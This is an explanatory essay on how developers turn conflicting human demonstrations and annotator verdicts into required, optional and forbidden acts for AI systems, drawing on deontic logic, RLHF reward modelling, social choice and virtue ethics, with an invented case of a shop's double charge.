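# Turning conflicting human demonstrations and judgements into required, permitted and forbidden acts

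## Demonstrations, verdicts and the three statuses of an act

Developers use data from people to shape much of how AI systems behave. Demonstrators show what to do in a situation. Judges, whom the technical literature mostly calls "annotators", look at what a person or a machine did and say whether it was acceptable, or which of two responses was better. Demonstrators disagree with one another and so do judges, but a system that learns from them still has to act in some way. Someone must therefore turn the conflicting examples and judgements into acts the system must do, may do and must not do. This work is partly statistical, because some people are careless or mistaken, and partly closer to politics, because others understand the case and hold a different view. The methods come from the logic of norms, social psychology, machine learning and the theory of voting.

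### Required, optional and forbidden

In a given situation, every act has exactly one of three statuses. It is required if one must do it, forbidden if one must not do it, and optional if one may do it or leave it undone. A permitted act is any act that is not forbidden, so it is either required or optional. In everyday speech, however, "may" usually implies that the act is optional. For example, "you may refund the customer" suggests that you may also keep the money.

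Logicians call this scheme the threefold classification, and they use "obligatory" for required and "impermissible" for forbidden. It belongs to deontic logic, the study of what follows from claims about duty and permission. Computer scientists who build norm-learning systems take it from the philosopher Paul McNamara's *Making room for going beyond the call* (1996), but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces much of it to medieval Islamic and European thought.

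One notion is enough to define the rest. Write O(p) for "p is required". Then:

- p is forbidden if O(not p);
- p is optional if neither O(p) nor O(not p);
- p is permitted if O(not p) does not hold.

The three statuses exclude one another only if O(p) and O(not p) never hold together. Under that assumption, the status of any act depends on whether one may do it and whether one may leave it undone. The act is optional if both are allowed, required if one may do it but may not leave it undone, and forbidden if one may leave it undone but may not do it. If neither is allowed, duties conflict, a case the scheme rules out by assumption. A careful person's verdicts will usually satisfy the assumption, but the pooled verdicts of several people may not.

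In the standard semantics, an act is required if it happens in every acceptable version of the world, permitted if it happens in some and forbidden if it happens in none. With good demonstrators in place of acceptable versions of the world, an act is required if all of them do it, permitted if some do and forbidden if none do.

The encyclopedia gives the example of a borrowed car. You must return it by noon, and the least you can do is return it with the charge it had when you took it. Buying your friend dinner goes beyond the call of duty. The dinner and your choice of route to the friend's house are both optional, but only the dinner is generous. Three statuses are too few to mark that difference, and *Supplement to Deontic Logic* (McNamara, 2010) draws a finer partition with twelve cells. Three are enough for deciding what a system must and must not do.

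### What people do and what they approve of

How often people do something is a poor guide to its status. In a 2024 survey by the *Harvard Crimson*, a student newspaper, 47% of 850 seniors said they had cheated (Fortune, 2026). Few of those students would call cheating permitted. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) uses cheating to make the same point. It describes a program that learns norms from English sentences and records each behaviour's status and prevalence separately for each context, with prevalence on a scale from "never" to "continuously". The program can therefore record an act as both impermissible and frequent without contradiction.

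In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990), the psychologists Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren draw the same distinction between descriptive norms (what most people do) and injunctive norms (what most people approve or disapprove of). They say the two are easy to confuse because people typically do what others approve of. The distinction matters most when the two differ. In one of their experiments, 139 visitors to a hospital returned to a parking garage and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. When the researchers had strewn the floor with litter, 41% of drivers threw the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% when the floor was clean. Among drivers who had just watched someone else drop a handbill, the figures were 54% on the littered floor and 6% on the clean one.

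General disapproval of littering was the same in the dirty garage and the clean one, but a learner that assumed common behaviour is permitted would have reached quite different conclusions about littering from each. The same problem affects any collection of demonstrations, because what people do depends on the setting, and only part of the setting bears on what they ought to do.

### Demonstrations, verdicts and comparisons

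A demonstration is a record of what a person did in a situation, offered as an example to learn from. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) define it as a reference of optimal behaviour for the system to imitate. They assume, as the field generally does, that the behaviour is optimal by the demonstrator's own standards. This strong assumption is more plausible for an expert driving a simulated robot than for a tired employee at the end of a shift.

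A verdict is a person's statement about the status or acceptability of an act. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents an early set of verdicts, with more than 130,000 examples. For the part on everyday morality, paid online workers wrote short scenarios in which the narrator does something clearly wrong, and matching ones in which the narrator does not. Another part pairs scenarios by the character trait they display. In one pair, which is close to the case below, a customer gets too much change from a clerk and either knowingly leaves with it or returns it at once. The data has two limitations as evidence about status. The everyday morality label records only whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way, so it separates forbidden acts from permitted ones but does not distinguish required acts from optional ones. The researchers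 also had several workers relabel each example and discarded those with low agreement, which makes sense for testing whether a model knows uncontroversial morality but removes the cases where people disagree.

A verdict can also differ from what the speaker believes. *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* (2024) describes a barista who yells at a customer to put on shoes just after being scolded by the boss. The barista may not care whether customers wear shoes. The paper therefore treats a verdict as evidence of what the speaker believes, with some probability that the speaker is being truthful.

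A comparison is a person's statement that one response is better than another. Developers favour comparisons because, as Metz and colleagues note, people are usually assumed to find relative judgements easier than absolute scores. People can also give numerical ratings or corrections, in which they improve on an imperfect attempt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how some early projects let judges mark how strongly they preferred a response on an eight-point scale, but kept only which response they preferred for training.

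### The shop case

The following case is invented, and so are all its numbers. An AI assistant handles the email of a small shop. While answering a routine question it finds that the shop has charged the customer twice for one order. The customer has not noticed. Five acts are open to the assistant:

1. tell the customer and refund the second charge;
2. refund it silently;
3. keep the money and stay silent;
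4. tell, refund and add a voucher as an apology;
5. tell, but leave it to the customer to claim the money.

The developers have records of ten shop workers who faced the same situation. Six told the customer and refunded the charge (act 1), three refunded silently (act 2) and one kept the money (act 3). Nobody did act 4 or act 5.

They also asked nine judges what a shop must do here. Three say that telling the customer and refunding the money are both required. Another three say that only telling is required, because the customer has to know and can then ask for the money. The remaining three say that only refunding is required, because an email is a courtesy once the money is back. No judge requires anything else, including offering the voucher or leaving it out, so the voucher is optional for all nine.

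Each view implies a status for each of the five acts:

| Act | Workers who did it (of 10) | Three judges: telling and refunding both required | Three judges: only telling required | Three judges: only refunding required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tell and refund | 6 | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| 2. Refund silently | 3 | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| 3. Keep the money silently | 1 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
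| 4. Tell, refund, add a voucher | 0 | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| 5. Tell, leave the customer to claim | 0 | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |

No cell contains "required", even for the strictest judges. They hold that the shop must tell the customer and give a refund, but not that it must do act 1 as a whole, since a shop that does act 4 instead has also done its duty. An act's status depends on how the act is described, and "tell the customer" is a different description from "tell, refund and do nothing more". A procedure that collects verdicts only on complete courses of action can therefore miss a duty that several of them share.

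The records and the verdicts also disagree, much as they do with cheating. One worker did what all nine judges forbid, and three refunded silently, which six judges forbid. No worker offered a voucher, though every judge would allow it. The shop may have had no vouchers, the workers may not have thought of offering one, or they may have believed it was wrong, and the records don't show which.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

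The best-known way to train a language model on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps.

1. People write good responses to sample prompts, and developers train the model to imitate these demonstrations.
2. The model produces two or more responses to the same prompt, and judges pick the better one or rank them all.
3. Developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives each response a single score, so that its scores predict the judges' choices.
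4. Developers train the first model further so that its responses earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it stood after step 1.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used this recipe to make InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors using a screening test, and used about 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for the final optimisation, which needed no new human labels. Judges preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. The team acknowledged that these were the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

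In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer training sequence, which also includes training on results a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. But no program can check whether a shop owes its customer an email, so training on questions like that has to rely on some form of judgement. Nobody outside the companies that build the newest models knows how much of their preference data comes from people and how much from other AI models.

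Step 3 usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired contests. Let r(y) be the score of response y. The probability that a judge prefers y to z is

P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. For each recorded comparison, training computes the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen response already scores much higher than the rejected one. It then adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss.

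Only the gap between scores enters the formula. Suppose six judges prefer telling and refunding to a silent refund, and three prefer the reverse. The best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 6/3, about 0.69. Nine unsure judges who each favoured telling two times in three would on average produce the same split, which gives the same gap. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) start from this observation in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Standard training treats judges as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. When people really hold different views, fitting one score in effect settles their dispute by a rule that nobody openly chose.

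### Why a ranking is not enough

Comparisons let a reward model rank acts, but they do not establish which acts are forbidden, and even the top-ranked act may be. Suppose the shop's outgoing email is down, so the assistant can only refund silently or keep the money. The silent refund easily ranks first, but six of the nine judges still consider it forbidden. They would want the assistant to hold the case until it can write to the customer. Lambert points out that the chosen response in a comparison is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that all the responses may be wrong.

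Optimising for a ranking treats the top-ranked act as required, even when it is only permitted. Judges may well like the voucher best, and optimisation then pushes the assistant towards handing one out every time, although all nine judges think the assistant may leave it out.

Step 4 adds a further difficulty, because it treats a forbidden act only as an act with a low score, and so makes it rarer without ruling it out. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of the optimisation, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose that after step 1 the assistant copies the ten workers in proportion, so that it tells and refunds in 60% of cases, refunds silently in 30% and keeps the money in 10%, and that these acts score 2, 1 and −1. With β at 1 the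 shares become 83.9%, 15.4% and 0.7%, so the assistant keeps the money about seven times in a thousand double charges. With β at 2 that share falls to 0.04%.

For a single act, a low enough score amounts to a prohibition in practice. But somebody has to decide which acts get a score that low and which are merely second best, and that decision is a judgement of status. With a score of 1, the silent refund still happens in 15% of cases. This is harmless if the judges who require only refunding are right, but a regular breach of duty if the other six are. Statuses alone are not enough either. All nine judges permit both act 1 and act 4, so choosing between them takes a preference or a look at the shop's budget for vouchers.

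## Choosing the judges and the question to put to them

Of the nine judges in the shop case, three require the shop to tell the customer and refund the money, three require only telling the customer, and three require only the refund. How the developers should interpret this split depends on why they asked nine people. If the judges stand in for the shop's owner, the owner can say which of them got it right. If they are there to show what customers expect, the split shows that customers' expectations differ. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for judges and argues that developers seldom make clear which one they have in mind.

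### What judges are for

Under the extension model, judges apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. A designer who disagrees with a judge can overrule the verdict, because the aim is only to reproduce what the designer thinks.

Under the evidence model, judges know something that the designers do not, so ignoring them would be irrational. They may know a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe. They may also show what a community believes, either because they understand the community well or because they are a fair sample of it.

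Under the authority model, verdicts count because of who gives them. Coyne compares the judges to a "mini-legislature", a random and representative group whose decision gives the developers a reason to act whether or not it is correct. A lone contractor lacks this authority because it comes from being representative. Coyne thinks the developers probably also have to consent to the group's authority.

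The choice of model settles many practical questions. The table gives Coyne's recommendations, with an invented question from the shop case for each role.

| Role of the judges | Whom to choose | A fitting question | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' views | People likely to judge as the owner would | Which reply best fits the shop's policy? | Compare with the owner's answers, or measure agreement | A single yes or no, with disagreement as noise |
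| Give evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, does the law require a refund? | Measure agreement | Usually a single yes or no |
| Give evidence of community opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community | Would most customers object to a silent refund? | Neither agreement nor the owner's answers | Keep the share who say yes |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Should the assistant be able to refund silently? | Neither agreement nor the owner's answers | By whatever rule is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

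Checking whether judges agree is sensible when they are all trying to find the same answer. It is the wrong check for an opinion poll, where a developer who drops the judges who disagree with the rest discards part of the result.

Coyne considers the roles of extension and authority flatly inconsistent, because designers who choose and correct judges by their own standards remove the independence that gave the judges authority. Evidence and authority are more compatible. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because jurors are drawn at random from the public. Extension can also include evidence if the designers want to follow the community's view.

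Coyne found all three models in the research literature. InstructGPT is the clearest case of extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", answered the judges' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Bai and colleagues, in a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, come closer to the evidence model. They let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not select them for agreement. Coyne's example of the authority model is "jury learning" (Gordon and colleagues, 2022), which models every judge in a dataset and lets the developer choose which groups decide, and in what proportions.

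This sorting relies mainly on how each team described its choices, and some cases could be sorted differently. Coyne places a 2022 DeepMind project under the evidence model because its judges reported whether a reply broke rules, such as one against offering financial advice. If the developers wrote the rules, the extension model fits about as well. The survey shows that the three models coexist, but it covers too few papers to show how common each one is.

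OpenAI told judges to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. When their role is this unclear, one judge may apply company policy, another their own conscience and a third a guess at public opinion. Coyne calls this mixture fragmentation, and suspects that it partly explains why judges so often disagree. Unclear roles can also let a company present its judges as independent experts or representatives while keeping control itself, and so seem to hand over responsibility that it still holds.

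Coyne proposes splitting the work into separate questions and matching the judges to each. Questions of fact and of community standards call for evidence. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, either extension or authority may be right. The developer has a fair claim to decide its product's tone, but a representative group has a better claim to decide political controversies. In the shop case, the owner can decide about vouchers, a lawyer can say whether the law requires a refund, and customers can say whether a silent refund would bother them. Coyne admits that when the answers conflict, someone must still decide how much each one counts.

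### The step that assigns a status

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, divide a machine's moral decision into three stages. Evaluation identifies the morally relevant features of each option and how they count for or against it. Assessment sorts the options into permissible, impermissible and obligatory. Decision then picks one of the permissible options, and may legitimately take cost or convenience into account. If no option is permissible, the system needs a fallback, such as asking a person or waiting. The six judges who forbid a silent refund would want such a fallback when the shop's email is down.

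Their example is a platform that must remove or keep a post with the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl". Three features matter: the picture shows a naked child, it is in the public domain, and it is a historical document. Removing the post has one feature in its favour, one against and one neutral. Keeping it has two in favour and one against. Counting only favourable features gives removal a score of 1 and keeping a score of 2.

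The same scores give different statuses depending on the rule used to assess them. If an option needs two favourable features to be permissible, keeping the post is the platform's only permissible choice. If any positive score is enough, both options are permissible. If a single unfavourable feature acts as a veto, neither is.

Baum and Slavkovik argue that asking people and combining their answers, instead of choosing such a rule directly, moves the moral choices rather than removing them. Someone still has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to record and weigh the answers, and which procedure turns them into a result. These choices shape the outcome, and they can be hard to see in a trained model.

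They direct the argument against *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), in which Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues say developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions from conflicting individual views. Conitzer and colleagues expect this to make the system fairer because more people have a say, make its answers more accurate because a varied group is less likely to miss something, and make the result more widely accepted. They suggest borrowing the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, or letting stakeholders elect or appoint representatives. They argue that developers who don't use social choice theory will still combine people's answers, but by a rule those developers haven't examined.

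The two sides are closer than they may seem. Conitzer and colleagues ask which people should give input, in what form and with what weight. They leave open whether to follow the democratic norm of counting everyone equally, since some judges have more experience than others. Baum and Slavkovik do not reject collective procedures. The two sides still disagree about whether a fair procedure can replace a moral argument.

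On that point Baum and Slavkovik have the better argument, because a vote cannot settle which questions should be put to a vote. They imagine someone who considers nudity wrong and wants their own phone to block it. Polling all users about what that phone may show would override a decision that arguably belongs to its owner. Similarly, in the shop case, the customer who paid twice may deserve more say than a bystander. Conitzer and colleagues are more convincing about what happens without a deliberate procedure, since standard reward-model training already settles such disputes by default.

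### Own view or written policy

Developers can ask judges for their own views or ask them to apply a policy someone else has written. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive. Descriptive data works like a detailed survey of beliefs, while prescriptive data suits a company that wants its model to apply one set of rules consistently. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets on subjective questions have not properly followed either approach, so they capture neither a range of beliefs nor a single one.

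To show the contrast, they randomly divided 60 judges into three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. Another applied detailed guidelines on hate speech. The control group answered the same question as the guideline group but with only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
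|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is (A − E) / (1 − E), where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. Most posts in such a set tend to get the same label, so even random labelling in the same proportions produces many matches. For the own-view group, E is about 67%, so the observed agreement of 73.9% is only about 7 percentage points above chance.

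The control group's result matters most for practice, because many instructions to judges are about as short as the ones this group received. Its judges had a sentence or two of policy defining what to look for, yet they agreed with each other no more than people giving their own opinion did, and they disagreed about much the same posts. Judges given so short a policy evidently fall back on their own views.

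High agreement under detailed guidelines shows that the judges applied the policy consistently, not that the policy is right. If the shop's guidelines said "always inform the customer of a billing error", all nine judges would presumably mark the silent refund as forbidden. Whoever wrote that guideline would have had to settle the disagreement instead, much as Baum and Slavkovik predict. Outsiders can at least read and challenge a written policy, but Röttger and colleagues warn that it can leave out minority views if the people who hold them have no part in writing it, and that no policy covers every case.

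Ordinary labels also don't show which rule led to a verdict. *Let Guidelines Guide You*, a 2024 follow-up, proposes that judges record the guidelines they applied to each item as well as the label they chose. A developer who later changes a rule can then find the verdicts that depended on it. The paper notes that an earlier project on antisemitism already asked for such records.

### Why comparisons cannot show what is forbidden

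Once the developers have their judges, they must decide what to ask. The usual choice is a comparison, and comparisons lack something that statuses need. In the Bradley-Terry model, which Halpern and colleagues set out in its general form, the probability that a judge prefers y to z depends only on r(y) − r(z). Add a constant c to every score, so that r′(y) = r(y) + c. Then

r′(y) − r′(z) = (r(y) + c) − (r(z) + c) = r(y) − r(z).

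Changing c doesn't change any predicted probability or the training loss, so no number of comparisons can provide evidence for one value of c over another.

The earlier shop example gave scores of 2 for telling and refunding, 1 for a silent refund and −1 for keeping the money. If a developer forbids any act that scores below zero, only keeping the money is forbidden. Adding 2 to every score would leave no act forbidden, while subtracting 3 from the original scores would forbid all three. All three sets of scores fit the judges' comparisons equally well. They also produce the same trained assistant, because adding a constant c to every score multiplies the weight of every act by e^(βc), and this factor cancels when the weights are scaled into probabilities that add up to one.

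Choosing a cut-off by hand does not solve the problem, because judges normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from one prompt to the next. A cut-off that works for double charges may be far too strict for late parcels. A real reward model's scores will have some level on each prompt, but the comparisons do not determine what that level should be.

Richer comparisons help distinguish judges who are unsure from judges who disagree with each other. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each judge can reveal the mix of opinions. But these comparisons still measure only differences between responses, so they do not establish the zero point.

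A verdict on whether an act is acceptable fixes the zero point. Suppose that all nine judges rank the three acts in the same order and share the scores above. The six who forbid a silent refund draw the line between forbidden and permitted somewhere between 1 and 2, while the other three draw it between −1 and 1. Their comparisons would be identical, so only asking for verdicts would reveal the difference.

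To separate required acts from optional ones, the developers also have to ask whether the assistant may leave the act undone. All nine judges say the assistant may tell the customer, but only three say it may choose not to, so the other six consider telling the customer required. All nine answer yes to both questions about the voucher, so the voucher is optional.

### Asking whether each response is acceptable

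Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tested acceptability questions in Malaysia, which they chose for its ethnic, religious and regional variety. For example, 1957 and 1963 can both be reasonable answers to the question of when Malaysia became independent, because the Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

The team drew topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and used them to generate prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Language models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google supplied three responses to each prompt. For each prompt, three participants marked each response as acceptable or not acceptable in the Malaysian context and gave a short reason. They could accept all, some or none of the responses. After filtering, the dataset contained 963 ratings from 20 participants on 107 prompts.

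On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three judges supported more than one response, so picking a single winner would discard at least one response with majority support. On 21 prompts only one response had a majority, and on one prompt none did. Individual judges also accepted more than one response to the same prompt in 225 of 321 cases. In one example, about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted some pragmatic advice, and two also accepted a reply that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

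The 79% is weaker evidence of shared views than it appears. Judges accepted 625 of the 963 responses, or 65%. If each judge had accepted each response at random with that probability, 72% of responses would have won a majority, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. Two or more responses would have won unanimous support on 18% of prompts, compared with 21.5% in the data. The high acceptance rate therefore accounts for almost all of the 79%, which does not show that judges converged on particular responses.

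Three judges per prompt is also very few. A response that 60% of the population would reject has a 35% chance of being accepted by at least two of three judges. Chua and colleagues suggest that 79% is probably a lower bound, because random assignment may have given some prompts to people unfamiliar with the issue. The margin of error is so wide that this claim is hard to support. They acknowledge that 20 participants cannot represent Malaysia.

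The study also simplifies what training discards. A reward model scores every response, and it should give similar scores to two responses with equal support. On 44 prompts, responses tied for the lead, so the "winner" depended on how the researchers broke the tie. Strong optimisation can still concentrate on a response with a narrow lead, but the study did not train a model to test whether this happens.

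The result for individual judges still holds. When people were free to accept several responses, they usually did. A forced choice would have recorded only their favourite. If two alternative responses are both acceptable, neither is required, but a record of favourites can make one look like the only right answer.

### Asking for a status directly

Some projects have asked for three labels instead of two. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) collects 155,000 norms that mark behaviour as "expected", "okay" or "unexpected" in a particular situation. These labels resemble required, optional and forbidden but match them poorly, because "expected" covers both behaviour "required by duty" and behaviour that people think highly likely, while "unexpected" covers both the forbidden and the merely rare. On these definitions, cheating at a university where half the students cheat could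 count as okay or as unexpected. Ziems and colleagues chose the wording to describe social life without prescribing conduct, and they warn against using the collection for advice.

Their treatment of disagreement is more useful. They gave each judge a setting and a behaviour and asked when each label would apply, instead of asking several judges to label the same case and then merging the labels. Drinking coffee in a café is fine for a customer but not for a barista at work. An act can also be permitted under each of two conditions but forbidden when both hold. A waiter may drink soda, and people may generally drink soda while working, but a waiter may not drink soda while working.

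Because different conditions can support different labels, the team did not treat agreement as a measure of quality, and it reports no step that merges conflicting labels. Instead, it had outside raters check a sample of the situations, and by majority vote they judged 55% fully correct. The raters may have been wrong about some of the rest. For example, one judge wrote that honouring one's ancestors is normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, and a rater who did not know the custom marked it as unexpected.

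The method could remove some apparent disagreements in the shop case. The three judges who require only a refund may be assuming that the customer's bank will send a notification. If they wrote that condition down, all nine judges might agree that only a refund is required for customers who get a notification, and that an email is also required for those who don't. Other disagreements would remain, but the developers would know more about what the judges disagree on.

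A system can also ask about the status of acts while it operates. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) took Pepper, a humanoid robot, to ten places on a university campus (two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens). At each place the robot could ask up to three yes-or-no questions about six actions, such as walking or talking loudly. An experimenter typed the answers, and the method assumes they are correct.

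The robot stored each answer as an interval between 0 and 1. The lower end shows how strongly the evidence supports permission, and the distance from the upper end to 1 shows how strongly the evidence counts against it. A yes gives [1, 1] and a no gives [0, 0]. In the first library the robot learned that it could not talk quietly, and in the second that it could, so the interval went from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. The wider interval shows that the answers conflict, but not whether the libraries had different rules or one answer was a mistake.

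Another weakness is that one yes and one no can leave the robot leaning either way, apparently depending on which came first. The published numbers of places, questions and stored answers imply that in six cases the robot asked about the same action in two places of the same kind, and got opposite answers each time. Four of these conflicts ended as [0, 0.5] and two as [0.5, 1]. The experimenter supplied the answers, so the trial doesn't show how often real people would disagree.

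Ayub and Wagner's framework covers obligatory, forbidden and permissible actions, but in the trial the robot asked only about permission. It could therefore learn that being quiet in a library is permitted, but not that it is required.

### Answers without a settled preference

All of these methods assume that the judge has a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this assumption is often false, and that developers should check it before working out how to combine the answers. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question at different times.

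They sort answers into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no real preference. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or a misreading of it. A genuine preference is relatively stable and carries the most information about what the person values.

To help tell them apart, developers can ask the same question again later, reword it without changing its meaning, change the order of the options, or check whether answers to related questions are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues were able to apply parts of this scheme to two existing datasets in which the same person had rated similar items on a 100-point scale.

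Researchers examining PRISM, a collection of ratings of conversations with language models, found 44 cases in which a judge scored an identical prompt and response at least 15 points apart. One judge scored a simple exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions apply only to answers already known to be inconsistent. They also depend on the researchers' reading of the content, since a case counted as a non-attitude when the exchange gave no plausible basis for a preference.

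In PluriHarms, 100 judges rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but were worded differently, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One judge gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

The more consistent half of the judges rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent judges changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not random noise that averages out. But a judge who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may partly select for severity. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether such filtering produces a better reward model is an open question.

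They also answer the objection that the judges were inconsistent only because they weren't paying attention. The inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and varied with the wording and content of the prompt. They answer the objection that repeating questions costs too much by saying that repeating even a small subset would be informative.

Developers can test whether a judge's verdicts on what is required, permitted or forbidden depend on wording by asking about the same act in two ways. A judge who answers yes to both "must the shop tell the customer?" and "may the shop leave the customer uninformed?" has contradicted themselves, and the developers can detect this without knowing which answer is right. They can ask the two questions some days apart and include "I have no settled view" as an option. Survey researchers have found that offering "I don't know" can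 change the distribution of answers dramatically.

These tests miss judges who answer consistently but understand the question differently. For example, one may take "must" to mean a legal duty and another may take it to mean good manners. Asking for a short reason, as the Malaysian study did, can reveal such differences. The tests also give developers a way to exclude people, and Conitzer and colleagues ask whether attempts to correct for human inconsistency could serve as a pretext for removing inconvenient feedback. Developers can reduce that risk by fixing the exclusion rule before they see any verdicts, and by also reporting the result with everyone included.

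## Reading statuses directly off what good people do

Developers could look at what good people do in a situation instead of asking people which acts are required, permitted or forbidden. Behaviour does not depend on how a questioner words "must" and "may". The simplest way to turn it into statuses is the all, some or none rule, which replaces deontic logic's acceptable versions of the world with good demonstrators. If k of n demonstrators do an act, it is required when k = n, optional when 0 < k < n, and forbidden when k = 0.

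An advantage of the rule is that its duties never conflict and at least one act is always permitted. Every demonstrator carries out a whole course of action, so if all of them do two things, it must be possible to do both. Duties collected from judges one question at a time can conflict or leave no act permitted.

### The rule's source in virtue ethics

The rule adapts an idea from virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character rather than duties or consequences. In *Virtue Theory and Abortion*, Hursthouse (1991) defines a right action as whatever a virtuous agent would do in the circumstances. A footnote allows two virtuous agents to choose differently and both act rightly. One may take her father off a life-support machine while another leaves hers on it, and neither thinks the other has done wrong. The word "some" in the rule corresponds to this footnote.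 In a 1999 book, Hursthouse added that the agent must be acting "characteristically". Kawall (2014), in *Qualified Agent and Agent-Based Virtue Ethics and the Problems of Right Action*, explains that this excludes someone who is drugged or extremely exhausted.

An act can be "right" without being required. Kawall notes that Hursthouse sometimes uses "right" for both duties and acts beyond duty, and more often for acts that deserve praise. Kawall's own proposal is closer to the all, some or none rule. An act is permissible if at least one virtuous observer would judge it permissible, and required if every such observer would judge it required. These observers are imaginary, fully informed and unimpaired. They judge acts without having to perform them, so an observer who would never think of offering a voucher can still see nothing wrong with it.

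Zagzebski (2010), in *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, also relies on more than behaviour. She defines a duty as an act that an admirable person would feel compelled to do and would feel guilty about not doing. In 2004 she similarly defined a wrong act as one that a person of practical wisdom would not normally do and would feel guilty about doing, a definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003). Birondo (2017), in *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, a review of Zagzebski's book of the same name, reports a later definition of duty in which such people would also blame others for neglecting it.

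Guilt and blame distinguish duties from habits. Good people generally brush their teeth every evening, but few feel guilty about skipping one. Records of behaviour don't show guilt or blame, so a system that learns only from such records applies only half of Zagzebski's definition.

Inferring statuses from such records requires assuming that the demonstrators are virtuous, that they acted in character, that every permitted act had a chance to appear, and that the learner's situation resembles theirs.

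### What the rule makes of the shop case

Suppose the developers treat the ten shop workers as good people and apply the rule to their records.

| Act | Workers who did it (of 10) | Status under the rule | Judges who permit it (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tell and refund | 6 | optional | 9 |
| 2. Refund silently | 3 | optional | 3 |
| 3. Keep the money silently | 1 | optional | 0 |
| 4. Tell, refund, add a voucher | 0 | forbidden | 9 |
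| 5. Tell, leave the customer to claim | 0 | forbidden | 3 |

Nothing is required. Keeping the money is permitted because one worker did it, and the voucher is forbidden because nobody offered one.

Splitting the acts into parts does not help. Nine of the ten workers refunded the money and six told the customer, so refunding and telling are both optional. Whether refunding is required depends on the one worker who kept the money. If the developers leave that worker out, all nine who remain gave a refund, so refunding becomes required and keeping the money becomes forbidden. Telling the customer stays optional and the voucher stays forbidden.

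### Why more records do not help

Real demonstrators are seldom as good as the rule requires. According to the encyclopedia, full virtue is rare, and even people who are clearly better than most have blind spots. Curzer (2023) argues that real people at best approximate the ideal character that the virtuous-agent criterion relies on.

Even a low rate of lapses defeats the rule. If 5% of otherwise good workers would keep the money, and workers act independently, the chance that at least one of n workers keeps it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

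| Demonstrators | Chance that at least one keeps the money | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 20 | 64% | 36% |
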